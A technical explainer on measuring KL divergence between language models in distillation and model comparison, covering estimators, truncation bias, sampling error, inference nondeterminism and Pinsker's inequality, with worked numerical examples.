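# KL divergence between language models: what it measures in distillation and model comparison, and what the estimates can support

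## What the KL divergence between two language models measures

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951. A language model is a probability distribution over text, so KL divergence can compare two language models. Researchers use it as the training loss in distillation, where a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". In model comparison, they use it to study what changed in a model after further training, and by how much.

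### The divergence after one prefix

A language model works on tokens, the words and word fragments into which a program called a tokenizer cuts text. Its input at each step is a prefix, which consists of the user's prompt and the response so far. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. To produce a response, software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that ends the response.

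Now give two models, p and q, the same prefix. The token-level divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. In words: draw tokens from p, take log p minus log q for each, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, although single terms of the sum can be negative. If q gives zero probability to a token that p can produce, the divergence is infinite. Softmax gives every token at least a sliver of probability, so in practice infinities appear mostly when someone cuts the distribution short.

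The size of a KL divergence is easier to understand as strength of evidence. For each token, log p minus log q measures how strongly that token favors p over q as the source of the text. KL(p||q) is the average strength of that evidence when p is the source. At 0.01 nats per token, an average token raises the odds in favor of p by about 1 percent.

### From one token to a whole response

Researchers usually care about whole responses rather than single tokens. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) treats a language model as a distribution over all finite strings. The sequence-level divergence is the same average taken over complete responses drawn from p, with log p minus log q computed for the whole response. It can't be summed directly because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>2500</sup> different responses of exactly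 500 tokens, so researchers usually have to estimate it from samples.

A chain rule joins the two levels:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{t}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\big\|\,q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the prefix before token t, and the expectation is an average over prefixes generated by p. The sequence-level divergence is therefore the expected sum of the token-level divergences along text from p. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof. The probability of a response is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the log ratio for the response is a sum of log ratios, one per token. The term for token t depends only on the text up to and including t, so averaging over later tokens leaves it unchanged. At each prefix, the average of this term over next tokens from p is by definition the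 token-level divergence, which is then averaged over p's prefixes.

The rule is much older than language models; *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) takes it from Cover and Thomas's textbook on information theory. Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks*, write it as one sum over all possible prefixes, each weighted by the probability that text from p begins with it. A prefix that p almost never generates therefore adds almost nothing to the sum, however much the two models differ after it.

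The chain rule also shows how small per-token divergences add up over a response. If the token-level divergence averages 0.01 nats and responses run to 500 tokens, the sequence-level divergence is 500 × 0.01 = 5 nats. The geometric average of the likelihood ratio between the two models is then about 1.01 per token and e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, per response. Reasoning traces of 5,000 tokens with the same per-token average would give 50 nats per response, so a per-response figure means little without the response length.

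Amini and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2, a small, older OpenAI model, to write positive film reviews. They measured KL(fine-tuned||original) at 6.76 per response.

### Direction

KL(p||q) and KL(q||p) generally differ, which is one reason the KL divergence is not a true distance. Practitioners still often call it a "KL distance", as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

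Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and after some prefix model p gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, while model q gives them 0.999999 and 0.000001. Both models give the first token nearly all the probability, but p produces the second once in a hundred draws on average, and q once in a million.

| | Common token's term | Rare token's term | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p\|\|q) | −0.0099 | +0.0921 | 0.082 |
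| KL(q\|\|p) | +0.0100 | −0.00001 | 0.010 |

KL(p||q) is eight times as large as KL(q||p) because it averages over draws from p, which produces the rare token often enough for the disagreement about it to affect the average. KL(q||p) averages over draws from q, which hardly ever include that token, so nearly all of its 0.010 comes from the slight disagreement about the common one. As q's probability for the rare token shrinks toward zero, KL(p||q) grows without limit, while KL(q||p) approaches about 0.01005.

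The two directions of KL divergence measure different errors. In distillation, forward KL, or KL(teacher||student), is large when the student gives almost no probability to tokens that the teacher uses, while reverse KL, or KL(student||teacher), is large when the student produces tokens to which the teacher gives almost no probability. For example, if the student has dropped a token that the teacher uses 1% of the time, forward KL is 0.082 and reverse KL is 0.010. These values are swapped if the student uses the token 1% of the time and the teacher almost never does. The choice of direction therefore changes what a student learns in training.

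### The Jensen–Shannon divergence

Some studies avoid the choice of direction with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q).$$

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, uses Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The team chose this measure because it is symmetric, cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.69 nats), and stays finite when one model gives zero probability to a token that the other allows. The upper bound prevents a few extreme tokens from dominating an average. Staying finite matters in practice because researchers often lack the memory to store probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and truncated distributions contain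 many zeros.

But the Jensen–Shannon divergence barely changes when a token goes from very unlikely under q to practically impossible. In the two-token example, it stays at about 0.0035 nats when q's probability for the rare token falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, while KL(p||q) rises from 0.082 to 0.22 nats. This insensitivity matters if the question is whether fine-tuning has removed a behavior or only made it rare.

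Jensen–Shannon divergence lacks the chain rule that KL divergence has, so its token-level values do not add up to the divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses. For example, token-level values that average 0.01 over 500 tokens sum to 5, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69. The token-level values are still good for locating where two models differ.

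### The choices behind a reported number

The meaning of a reported divergence depends on six largely independent choices: the direction, the source of the prefixes, the level (token or sequence), the part of the vocabulary included in the sum, the temperature, and the set of prompts. *DOPD* (2026), a distillation study, pairs each of forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence with each of three treatments of the vocabulary, and every pairing gives a different loss.

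The prefix source is easy to confuse with the direction, because both involve drawing text from a model. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) treats them as separate settings. The prefix source determines which model writes the prefixes, and the direction determines which model supplies the token to score at each prefix. A researcher can compute KL(teacher||student) at every position of a text that the student wrote and use the result as a loss. This loss is not the sequence-level divergence in either direction, because the chain rule for KL(teacher||student) requires prefixes from the teacher.

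The same problem arises with a fixed corpus, which is convenient because every pair of models can be compared on the same text without generating any. Suppose p and q both generate two-token responses, which begin with A with probability 0.99 and with B with probability 0.01. Their next-token distributions are identical after A, but after B the token-level divergence KL(p||q) is 1 nat. The sequence-level divergence is therefore 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 nats. If half the texts in the corpus begin with B, summing the token-level divergences along each text and averaging over the texts gives 0.5 nats, which is fifty times too high. If no text begins with B, the result is zero, even though the models differ.

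The corpus figures correctly measure how much the models disagree on that corpus. That may well be the more useful measure if, for example, the corpus consists of medical records and the models will process medical records. But the figures don't reliably measure how different the models' own responses are. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) acknowledges this limitation of its own training loss. The paper proves the chain rule for its setting but then trains on prefixes from a dataset, and it identifies that substitution as the only step at which the loss stops being the exact divergence.

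*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) replaces the average over many texts with the sum of token-level divergences along a single long text, relying on a law of large numbers. This shortcut still takes its prefixes from the right source, provided the first model generated the text. The text must also be long enough to contain the different kinds of prefix in roughly the proportions in which that model generates them, which is unlikely if it covers only one subject.

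Computing KL divergence over the full vocabulary requires every token's probability from both models at every position. To avoid this, many researchers sum over only the K most probable tokens. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) calls the result biased because it discards the probability outside the chosen set. In the two-token example, keeping only the more probable token gives a KL(p||q) of −0.0099, although the true value is 0.082 and KL divergence cannot be negative. The error is this large because the omitted token contributes the only positive term in the sum.

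*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses this by keeping the student's top K tokens separate and pooling all the others into a single bucket, treated as one token. Pooling can lower a KL divergence but never raise it, so the result is a lower bound on the full-vocabulary value at each prefix. The option that takes the least compute is to score one sampled token per prefix, which requires only one probability from the teacher, as *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) notes. The average of this estimate over many draws from the first model approaches the full-vocabulary value, but the estimate from a single draw can be far off.

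Software divides the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. Values above 1 flatten the distribution. Distillation often uses them because, as Lambert explains, a flatter teacher distribution shows more about how the less likely options relate to each other. Temperature also changes the divergence, even when the models and logits stay the same. In the two-token example, KL(p||q) is about 0.33 at temperature 2 instead of 0.082.

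Finally, the divergence depends on the prompts. The reported figure is usually an average over a set of them, and a model fine-tuned on film reviews may have changed a lot on film reviews and hardly at all on arithmetic. Amini and colleagues' figure of 6.76 is an average over 512 openings of film reviews, each two to eight tokens long, with responses drawn from the fine-tuned model. The values in *Sparse but Critical* come mainly from competition mathematics. They are Jensen–Shannon divergences at single positions in text from the model after reinforcement learning, mostly computed on truncated distributions, and no formula converts between them and figures like Amini and colleagues'.

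The token-level sum requires the two models to share a vocabulary, because it pairs p's probability for each token with q's probability for the same token. If one tokenizer treats "unlikely" as a single token and the other splits it into "un" and "likely", some probabilities have no counterpart. Lambert notes that distillation from a teacher's token probabilities often requires a shared tokenizer for this reason. A model and its fine-tuned descendant normally share one, but a student and teacher from different companies often do not. Comparing them then requires either the probabilities of whole texts or some mapping between the vocabularies.

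### A loss to lower, a measurement to interpret

In distillation, training adjusts the student's parameters while the teacher stays fixed. Ordinary training on text uses only the token that came next, whereas the teacher's distribution also gives the probability of each alternative. The simplest method runs both models over existing text and trains the student to lower KL(teacher||student) at each position. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher assigns probabilities to it, usually with KL(student||teacher) as the loss. Both methods aim to improve the student, so the loss is mainly useful for tracking whether training is still making progress.

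In a comparison, neither model changes. A researcher runs a base model and a fine-tuned model over the same tokens, converts their logits to log-probabilities and subtracts. The result can show at which tokens fine-tuning altered the predictions or, when summed along the fine-tuned model's own responses, how far the model has moved overall. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses KL divergence for both training and measurement. Developers subtract a multiple of KL(fine-tuned||reference) from the reward to keep the model close to where it started, and they often plot the same quantity to track how far it has drifted.

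Which errors matter depends on how the divergence is used. A training loss only needs to give useful gradients, so a constant error in its value does no harm. Many distillation programs minimize the cross-entropy, which equals KL(teacher||student) plus the teacher's entropy, a measure of how spread out the teacher's predictions are. Because the teacher is fixed, lowering the cross-entropy also lowers the divergence. But if the teacher's entropy averages 1.2 nats per token, a student that matches the teacher exactly still has a loss of 1.2. Someone who mistook that loss for the divergence would conclude that the student had failed, when the divergence is actually zero.

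A training loss can omit part of the KL divergence's gradient. When the student writes the prefixes, changing its parameters changes both its next-token probabilities and which prefixes it will write. The exact gradient that Amini and colleagues derive has a term for each effect. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes a popular implementation that computes a gradient for each token's divergence separately and adds them up, which omits the term for the prefixes. According to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, the on-policy recipe from Thinking Machines Lab also keeps only the immediate effect of each token. Testing the finished student shows whether such a shortcut is acceptable.

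If a comparison of two models reports a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token, that number is itself the evidence, with no separate test to check it. A reader therefore has to know how large it would have been with other prompts, and what the same procedure reports when it compares a model with itself.

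## Estimator tests: how far a measured divergence can be off

Two researchers who compare the same models on the same prompts will usually report different divergences, because each draws a different sample of responses. The size of the difference depends on the estimator, the formula that turns a sample into a number. An estimator is unbiased if its results average out to the true value over repeated samples. Its variance measures how widely single results scatter around their average, and its standard error is the square root of the variance. Sampling more text reduces the variance but does not remove bias.

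### The three estimators

Suppose a researcher draws M responses from p and computes for each response y the log ratio f(y) = log p(y) − log q(y), which is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. The sampled-token estimator is the plain average:

$$\hat D_{\text{sampled}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} f\big(y^{(m)}\big),\qquad \mathrm{Var}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[f]}{M}.$$

The average of f over responses sampled from p is an unbiased estimate of KL(p||q), because KL(p||q) is by definition the expected value of f under p. Halving the estimate's standard error takes four times as many responses. Individual values of f can be negative, and so can their sample average, although the true divergence cannot.

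Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, proposed a correction that gets rid of the negative values. The ratio-corrected estimator adds q(y)/p(y) − 1 to every log ratio:

$$\hat D_{\text{ratio}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[f\big(y^{(m)}\big)+\frac{q(y^{(m)})}{p(y^{(m)})}-1\right].$$

The addition leaves the long-run average alone. Over responses from p, the ratio q(y)/p(y) averages to the sum of p(y) × q(y)/p(y), which is the sum of q(y), or 1. (This requires that p can produce everything q can produce.) No term is negative, because log r never exceeds r − 1. From the variance formula that Amini and colleagues derive, one gets

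$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac1M\Big(\mathrm{Var}[f]+\mathrm{Var}[q/p]-2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)-2\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big).$$

The correction reduces the noise only if Var[q/p] is less than twice the sum of the two divergences. Var[q/p] becomes very large when q often generates responses that p almost never generates.

The full-vocabulary estimator uses the sampled responses only as a supply of prefixes. At every position it takes the exact token-level divergence, and it adds these up along each response:

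$$\hat D_{\text{full}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid y^{(m)}_{<t})\,\big\|\,q(\cdot\mid y^{(m)}_{<t})\big).$$

This estimator is unbiased by the chain rule and never negative. Its variance is the variance of the inner sum, divided by M. Amini and colleagues call it "Rao–Blackwellized", after a classical method that reduces variance by replacing a random quantity with its average given what is already known. Here the prefix is known and the next token is random.

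### A rare token in 100 draws

In the two-token example, the rare token has probability 0.01 under p and one in a million under q, and KL(p||q) is 0.082. The log ratio is −0.010 for the common token and 9.21 for the rare one. With 100 draws from p, the estimate depends only on how often the rare token is drawn.

| Rare tokens in 100 draws | Share of experiments | Sampled-token estimate | Ratio-corrected estimate |
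|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | −0.010 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.174 | 0.164 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.267 or more | 0.246 or more |

When the rare token never appears in the sample, the ratio-corrected estimate is non-negative but about 1,600 times too small. It may be more misleading than a negative estimate, which at least shows that the sample was too small, though readers rarely see both.

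With 100 draws, the standard error is 0.092 for the sampled-token estimator and 0.082 for the ratio-corrected one, both about as large as the divergence itself. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the divergence takes about 12,500 draws without the correction and 9,900 with it. The full-vocabulary estimator gives the divergence, 0.082, without sampling because there is only one prefix.

To estimate KL(q||p), the researcher draws from q instead, and the ranking of the estimators reverses. The common token's log ratio is now +0.01005 and the true divergence is 0.01004, so the sampled-token estimate is almost exactly right when the rare token does not appear, which is the case in 99.99% of experiments with 100 draws. In those experiments, the ratio-corrected estimate is 0.00005, or 200 times too low. In the remaining 0.01%, one rare token, for which p/q is 10,000, raises the estimate to about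 100. The average over all experiments is correct, but a researcher who runs only one will almost always get the low estimate.

Schulman tested the correction on normal distributions, for which the exact divergence is easy to calculate. For two distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0.1 apart, the correction cut the standard deviation of a single-draw estimate from 20 to 1.42 times the true divergence. With means 1 apart, the cut was only from 2 to 1.7 times. The variance formula reproduces both corrected figures. It also shows that with means 2 apart, a case Schulman did not test, the correction raises the standard deviation from 1 to 3.5 times the true divergence. The correction works best on models that are nearly identical everywhere, and it makes estimates noisier when they are far apart.

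Reinforcement-learning code often contains another of Schulman's formulas, k2, which averages half the squared log ratio. Its bias is 0.2% for the curves 0.1 apart and 25% for the curves 1 apart. In the two-token example it averages 0.42, five times the true value.

### The test on GPT-2

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on the film-review version of GPT-2 before and after preference tuning. They tuned it with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favor the preferred one. A sentiment classifier picked the more positive review in each pair. For each of 512 review openings, they drew 4,000 responses from the tuned model, split them into groups of 1, 5 or 10, and applied each estimator to every group. They reported the mean and standard deviation over the groups.

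| Estimator of KL(tuned\|\|original) | 1 response per prompt | 5 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled-token | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Full-vocabulary | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |
| Ratio-corrected | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |

The means are the same in every column because the columns group the same 4,000 responses in different ways, and grouping doesn't change the mean of the group averages. Matching means therefore aren't evidence that an estimator is unbiased in small samples, which has to be shown mathematically.

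The ±0.16 is almost certainly the standard error of an average over all 512 prompts, with one response to each. It is far too small to be the scatter of single responses to one prompt. The ratio q/p must average 1 over responses from p, so if log(p/q) is roughly normally distributed, its variance must be twice its mean. With a mean of 6.76, the variance is 13.5 and the standard deviation is 3.7 nats. Dividing 3.7 by the square root of 512 gives 0.16. An estimate from a single response to a single prompt would typically be off by nearly 4 nats.

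Every group also uses the same 512 prompts, so the ± excludes uncertainty from the choice of prompts. It also excludes variation between tuning runs, because there was only one tuned model.

The drop from 0.16 to 0.11 means that the full-vocabulary estimator removed about half of the variance, as doubling the number of responses would. The remaining noise comes from which prefixes happened to be sampled from p. In the earlier example, the two models differ only after B, which begins 1% of their responses. In 37% of experiments with 100 responses, no response begins with B, so the full-vocabulary estimate is exactly zero instead of 0.01.

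Amini and colleagues also state, as a theorem, that the full-vocabulary estimator never has a larger variance than the sampled-token estimator. That is true at each position, but it can fail for the sum over positions. Suppose p writes "a c" half the time and "b" the other half. Model q begins with "a" 60% of the time and with "b" 40%, and after "a" it writes "c" two times out of three. Then q gives each of p's two responses a probability of 0.4, so the log ratio is log(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 for both, and the sampled-token estimator has zero variance. The full-vocabulary estimate is 0.426 for "a c" and 0.020 for "b", so its variance is larger. The proof wrongly treats the terms for different positions as if they came from independent responses. They come from the same response, so a low log ratio at one position can cancel a high one at the next. This exact cancellation is contrived, and the full-vocabulary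 estimator consistently had the smallest scatter across prompts in the GPT-2 test, so it is still the best default.

### Why the ratio-corrected estimate came out low

The ratio-corrected estimator is unbiased in theory, but its mean in the GPT-2 test was 0.48 too low. Amini and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability in computing q/p, but the cause may be simpler. The estimators used the same responses, so a gap of 0.48 means that q/p averaged about 0.52 in the sample instead of 1. We would expect this if the original model puts nearly half of its probability on reviews that the tuned model almost never generates. The sample would then lack the few responses with very large ratios that bring the average up to 1, as in the two-token example with draws from q.

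The prompt-by-prompt results fit this reading. The correction did worst on neutral and negative openings, and Amini and colleagues trace its variance to negative reviews that were likely under the original model. They also gave the correction an adjustable weight, fitted on 1,000 samples. The mean returned to 6.76, but the ± at one response was 0.16, no smaller than without the correction.

This test applies the correction to the probability of a whole response. Zhang and Ba (2026) note in *EMA Policy Gradient* that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, applies it token by token. The ratio for one token is usually much closer to 1 than the product of hundreds of such ratios, so the 2.54 is not evidence against the per-token version, which the GPT-2 test did not include.

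Both versions need tokens sampled from the first model, p. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on tokens from any other source, the ratio-corrected result no longer estimates either KL divergence. It is still non-negative, so its sign doesn't reveal the mistake. On human-written text, the sampled-token average of log p minus log q is the difference between the two models' prediction losses, and it is negative if q predicts the text better. On a fixed corpus, only the full-vocabulary formula still gives a true token-level divergence at each prefix.

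### Keeping only the top tokens

The full-vocabulary estimator needs little extra computation because, as Amini and colleagues point out, a model already calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary each time it generates one. The obstacle is the memory needed to store the probabilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, one position takes 200 kilobytes and a 500-token response takes 100 megabytes. According to *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026), production systems that generate text for reinforcement learning store only the K highest probabilities and the total probability of the remaining tokens.

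Truncation doesn't necessarily save time. *JuDi* (2026), a study of faster text generation, found that the full-vocabulary sum was 1.8 times as fast as the fastest top-K variant, because finding the top K tokens took longer than adding up all the terms. A researcher who can run both models side by side has little reason to truncate, because the program can compute the divergence at each position and then discard the probabilities.

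If the stored data contain only the top K, pooling the other tokens into one bucket still leaves an error. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) gives its exact size:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{pooled}}=p_{\text{tail}}\cdot\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\tilde q),$$

where p<sub>tail</sub> is the probability that p gives to the bucket, and p̃ and q̃ are the two models' distributions within the bucket, rescaled to add up to 1. The paper describes both factors as small. The first usually is, but the second has no upper limit.

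Suppose 20 tokens share 98% of the probability evenly under both models. Another token, say the first word of a refusal, has probability 1% under p and one in a million under q. The remaining tokens share the rest in the same proportions under both models. With K = 20, the bucket holds 2% under each model, so the pooled divergence is zero, while the true value is 0.085. With K = 21, the refusal token is no longer in the bucket, and the pooled divergence is exact.

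*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* considers another treatment, spreading the leftover probability evenly over the unseen tokens. This matters for the paper's aim of predicting whether a training step will raise or lower the divergence. It doesn't change the KL value, because if both tails are flat, every unseen token has the same log ratio as the bucket.

Zhang and Ba remove the bias for any k with one extra draw. Their estimator computes the exact terms for the top k tokens, draws a single token from the rest, and multiplies that token's log ratio by the tail's total probability. In the example with the refusal, half of the draws from p's tail are the refusal token and contribute 0.02 × 9.21 = 0.184. The other half contribute −0.014, so the average is 0.085. The standard deviation at one position is 0.10, against 0.92 for the sampled-token estimator, so the same precision takes about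 86 times fewer draws.

The extra draw adds noise, and Zhang and Ba don't recommend it in every case. In a synthetic test of gradients, it beat plain truncation only above a certain sample size, and they suggest considering plain truncation when k is large. When measuring a divergence, though, a comparison may average over hundreds of thousands of positions, which reduces the noise but not the truncation bias.

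### Estimating from text alone

A company that serves a model over the internet may return text without probabilities, in which case the obvious substitute is to count how often each token appears. In the two-token example, where the true divergence is 0.082, 100 draws from q almost never include the rare token. The count-based divergence is then infinite in the 63% of experiments where p's 100 draws include that token, and zero in the 37% where they don't.

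A common fix for unseen tokens is to add a small constant to every count. If the rare token appears once in p's sample and not at all in q's, adding 1 gives a divergence of 0.0038 and adding 0.5 gives 0.0065. The constant largely determines the estimate, because 100 draws from q are too few to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a thousand.

Count-based estimates can also be too high. For two identical models with V possible tokens and n draws from each, the estimated divergence averages about (V − 1)/n when n is large. With 1,000 tokens and 100,000 draws from each model, sampling noise alone adds about 0.01 nats after a single prefix. Counting works even less well for whole responses, because long ones hardly ever repeat. Rubenstein, Bousquet and colleagues note that estimating a divergence of this family from samples is provably hard under weak assumptions about the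 distributions. Their method avoids this difficulty by assuming much more about how the data arise.

KL(unknown||reference) equals the average of −log reference(y) over the unknown model's responses y, minus the unknown model's entropy. A researcher who can run only the reference model can estimate the average from the unknown model's responses, but not the entropy, which requires the unknown model's own probabilities.

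Text can, however, be used to answer the weaker question of whether the two distributions are the same. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the auditing of a commercial model as a two-sample test. The auditor collects responses from a trusted copy and from the company's service, with the same vocabulary and decoding settings, and tests whether one distribution could have produced both sets. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the test uses the maximum mean discrepancy. The auditor defines a similarity between two responses, for example by the number of positions at which their characters differ, then compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity across the two sets. If both sets come from one distribution, these averages should agree up to sampling noise.

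*DiFR* also describes a rank-based test for auditors who can run the reference model. The test draws one response per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the reference model, and scores each by how its tokens rank in the reference model's probabilities. If the two models are the same, the score of the service's response is equally likely to fall at any position among the reference scores.

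Detecting a difference takes far less data than measuring it. In the two-token example, seeing the rare token six times in a sample from p and never in an equally large sample from q would be fairly convincing evidence that the models differ. If they were the same, all six occurrences would fall in one sample only 1 time in 32. It takes about 600 draws from each model to get six occurrences from p on average, whereas measuring KL(p||q) to within 10% took 12,500 draws even with both models' probabilities known. But the test doesn't measure the size of the difference, and with only 100 draws it would usually have found nothing. A failure to detect a difference is weak evidence that two models are equal unless the auditor also works out how large a difference the test would have detected.

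### Error bars by prompt

Dividing the standard deviation of the token values by the square root of the number of tokens gives an error bar that is too narrow, because tokens from the same response are not independent. For example, a response that strays into a subject on which fine-tuning changed the model will contain many high-divergence tokens. If each response has L tokens and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (L − 1)ρ times what it would be if the tokens were independent. With 500 tokens per response and a correlation of 0.05, the variance is about 26 times as large, and the true standard error is about five times the reported one.

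Resampling by prompt, a form of the bootstrap, avoids the problem. From a set of 512 prompts, the program draws 512 at random with replacement, keeps every response to each chosen prompt, and recomputes the divergence. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the error bar spans the middle 95% of the results. For a per-token figure, each round should divide its total divergence by its own total number of tokens, since response lengths vary. When comparing how far two fine-tuned models have moved from the same base model, it is better to use the same resampled prompts for both in each round and take the difference between their divergences. The effect of prompts on which both models moved a lot then largely cancels out.

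For a fixed total number of responses, more prompts are better than more responses per prompt, because they reduce the scatter between prompts as well as within them. Amini and colleagues needed 4,000 responses per prompt to study the estimators themselves. For measuring only the divergence on film reviews, one response to each of many more openings would be better.

Resampling cannot recover outcomes missing from the sample. In the two-token example, 37% of experiments with 100 draws contain no rare token. Every log ratio is then −0.010, so every resample has the same average, and the error bar has zero width around an impossible value, since KL divergence is never negative. As a rule of thumb, an event absent from n independent draws may still have a probability of up to about 3/n, so 100 responses without a refusal are compatible with refusals in about 3% of responses.

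### The noise floor

Even with perfect sampling, the measured divergence between a model and itself can be nonzero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains the source of much of this noise floor. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Software that serves a language model processes several requests together as a batch, and the batch size changes that order. On a shared server, other people's requests therefore alter the logits slightly.

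The company sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so all the answers should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

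In a separate reinforcement-learning experiment, Thinking Machines Lab compared the probabilities from the program that generated the text with those from the program that trained the model. The divergence stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes in a stable run, and it was exactly 0 once the two programs' results matched bit for bit. For small differences, KL is about half the average squared log ratio, so 0.001 corresponds to typical errors of about 4.5% in a token's probability. If the figure is per token, it adds up to half a nat over a 500-token response. Rounding errors in either direction increase the KL divergence, so they do not average out to zero.

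Measuring the floor takes one additional run of the base model, compared against the first run and using a different batch size. Thinking Machines Lab found that identical batches give identical results every time, so without that change the measured floor would be zero. If the two models in the real comparison ran on different software, the two base model runs should too. A per-token divergence of 0.002 above a floor of 0.001 may be real. Without the floor, a reader can't tell how much of the divergence is rounding.

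### Picking out the largest values

Researchers often look for the tokens on which fine-tuning changed the model most. If they rank tokens by sampled log ratios, the top tokens will mostly be there because of sampling chance. In the two-token example, a single draw of the rare token has a log ratio of 9.21, while the divergence at that prefix is 0.082. Ranking by full-vocabulary divergences avoids this, because each value is exact for its prefix apart from rounding.

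Rounding still matters when there are many positions. Among 50,000 unchanged tokens, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 2,500. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, the simplest correction divides 5% by 50,000 and requires a p-value below one in a million for each token. A more practical threshold comes from the noise-floor runs, in which the researcher compares the base model with itself on the same text at many different batch sizes and records the largest divergence each time. If a token's divergence in the real comparison exceeds nearly all of these maxima, rounding is unlikely to explain its rank.

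A large divergence at one prefix can be real without being typical of other text. If someone looks through thousands of words and reports that "however" changed most, the figure is probably too high, since "however" ranked first partly because its occurrences in that sample happened to be extreme. The researcher can fix this by picking the words on one half of the prompts and reporting their average divergence on the other half, with an error bar from resampling the prompts in that second half.

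## Theorems and their tests: what a small divergence implies

A small divergence with a sound error bar shows that two models give similar probabilities to the outputs used in the comparison. Researchers usually want to conclude more, such as that the models behave alike or work alike internally. Theorems older than language models show that a small divergence guarantees similar behavior, though the guarantee weakens quickly as responses get longer. A 2025 theorem shows that a small divergence alone guarantees nothing about how similar the models' internal representations are.

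### Limits on behavior

Take any yes-or-no property of a response, such as whether it contains a refusal or passes a software test. Probability theory calls the set of responses with that property an event, A. Pinsker's inequality limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two models:

$$|p(A)-q(A)|\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

At 0.02 nats per response, the limit is √0.01 = 0.1. If one model refuses 30% of the time, the other must refuse between 20% and 40%. The same limit holds for the average of any score between 0 and 1, so the two models' accuracy on the same prompts can't differ by more than 10 percentage points.

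According to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), Pinsker published the first inequality of this kind in 1964, and later authors sharpened it. The improvements hardly matter when the divergence is small. For example, a term that Kullback added in 1967 raises the divergence needed for a difference of 0.1 in an event's probability from 0.02 to 0.02004 nats. The formula also depends on how the total variation distance is defined. *New Upper bounds for KL-divergence Based on Integral Norms* (2024) states the formula with the distance defined as twice the largest difference in any event's probability, but many other texts leave out the factor of two.

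The proof starts by sorting all responses into two buckets, those with the property and those without. Pooling never raises a KL divergence, so the divergence between the two-bucket distributions is at most KL(p||q). If the property has probability a under p and b under q, the two-bucket divergence is

$$a\log\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b},$$

and some calculus shows that this is never less than 2(a − b)². Rearranging gives Pinsker's inequality.

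The difference in probability is the same whichever model comes first, so a researcher who knows the divergence in both directions can use the smaller one to limit the difference. In the two-token example, KL(p||q) = 0.082 implies a difference of at most 0.20, and KL(q||p) = 0.010 implies at most 0.07. The actual difference is 0.01.

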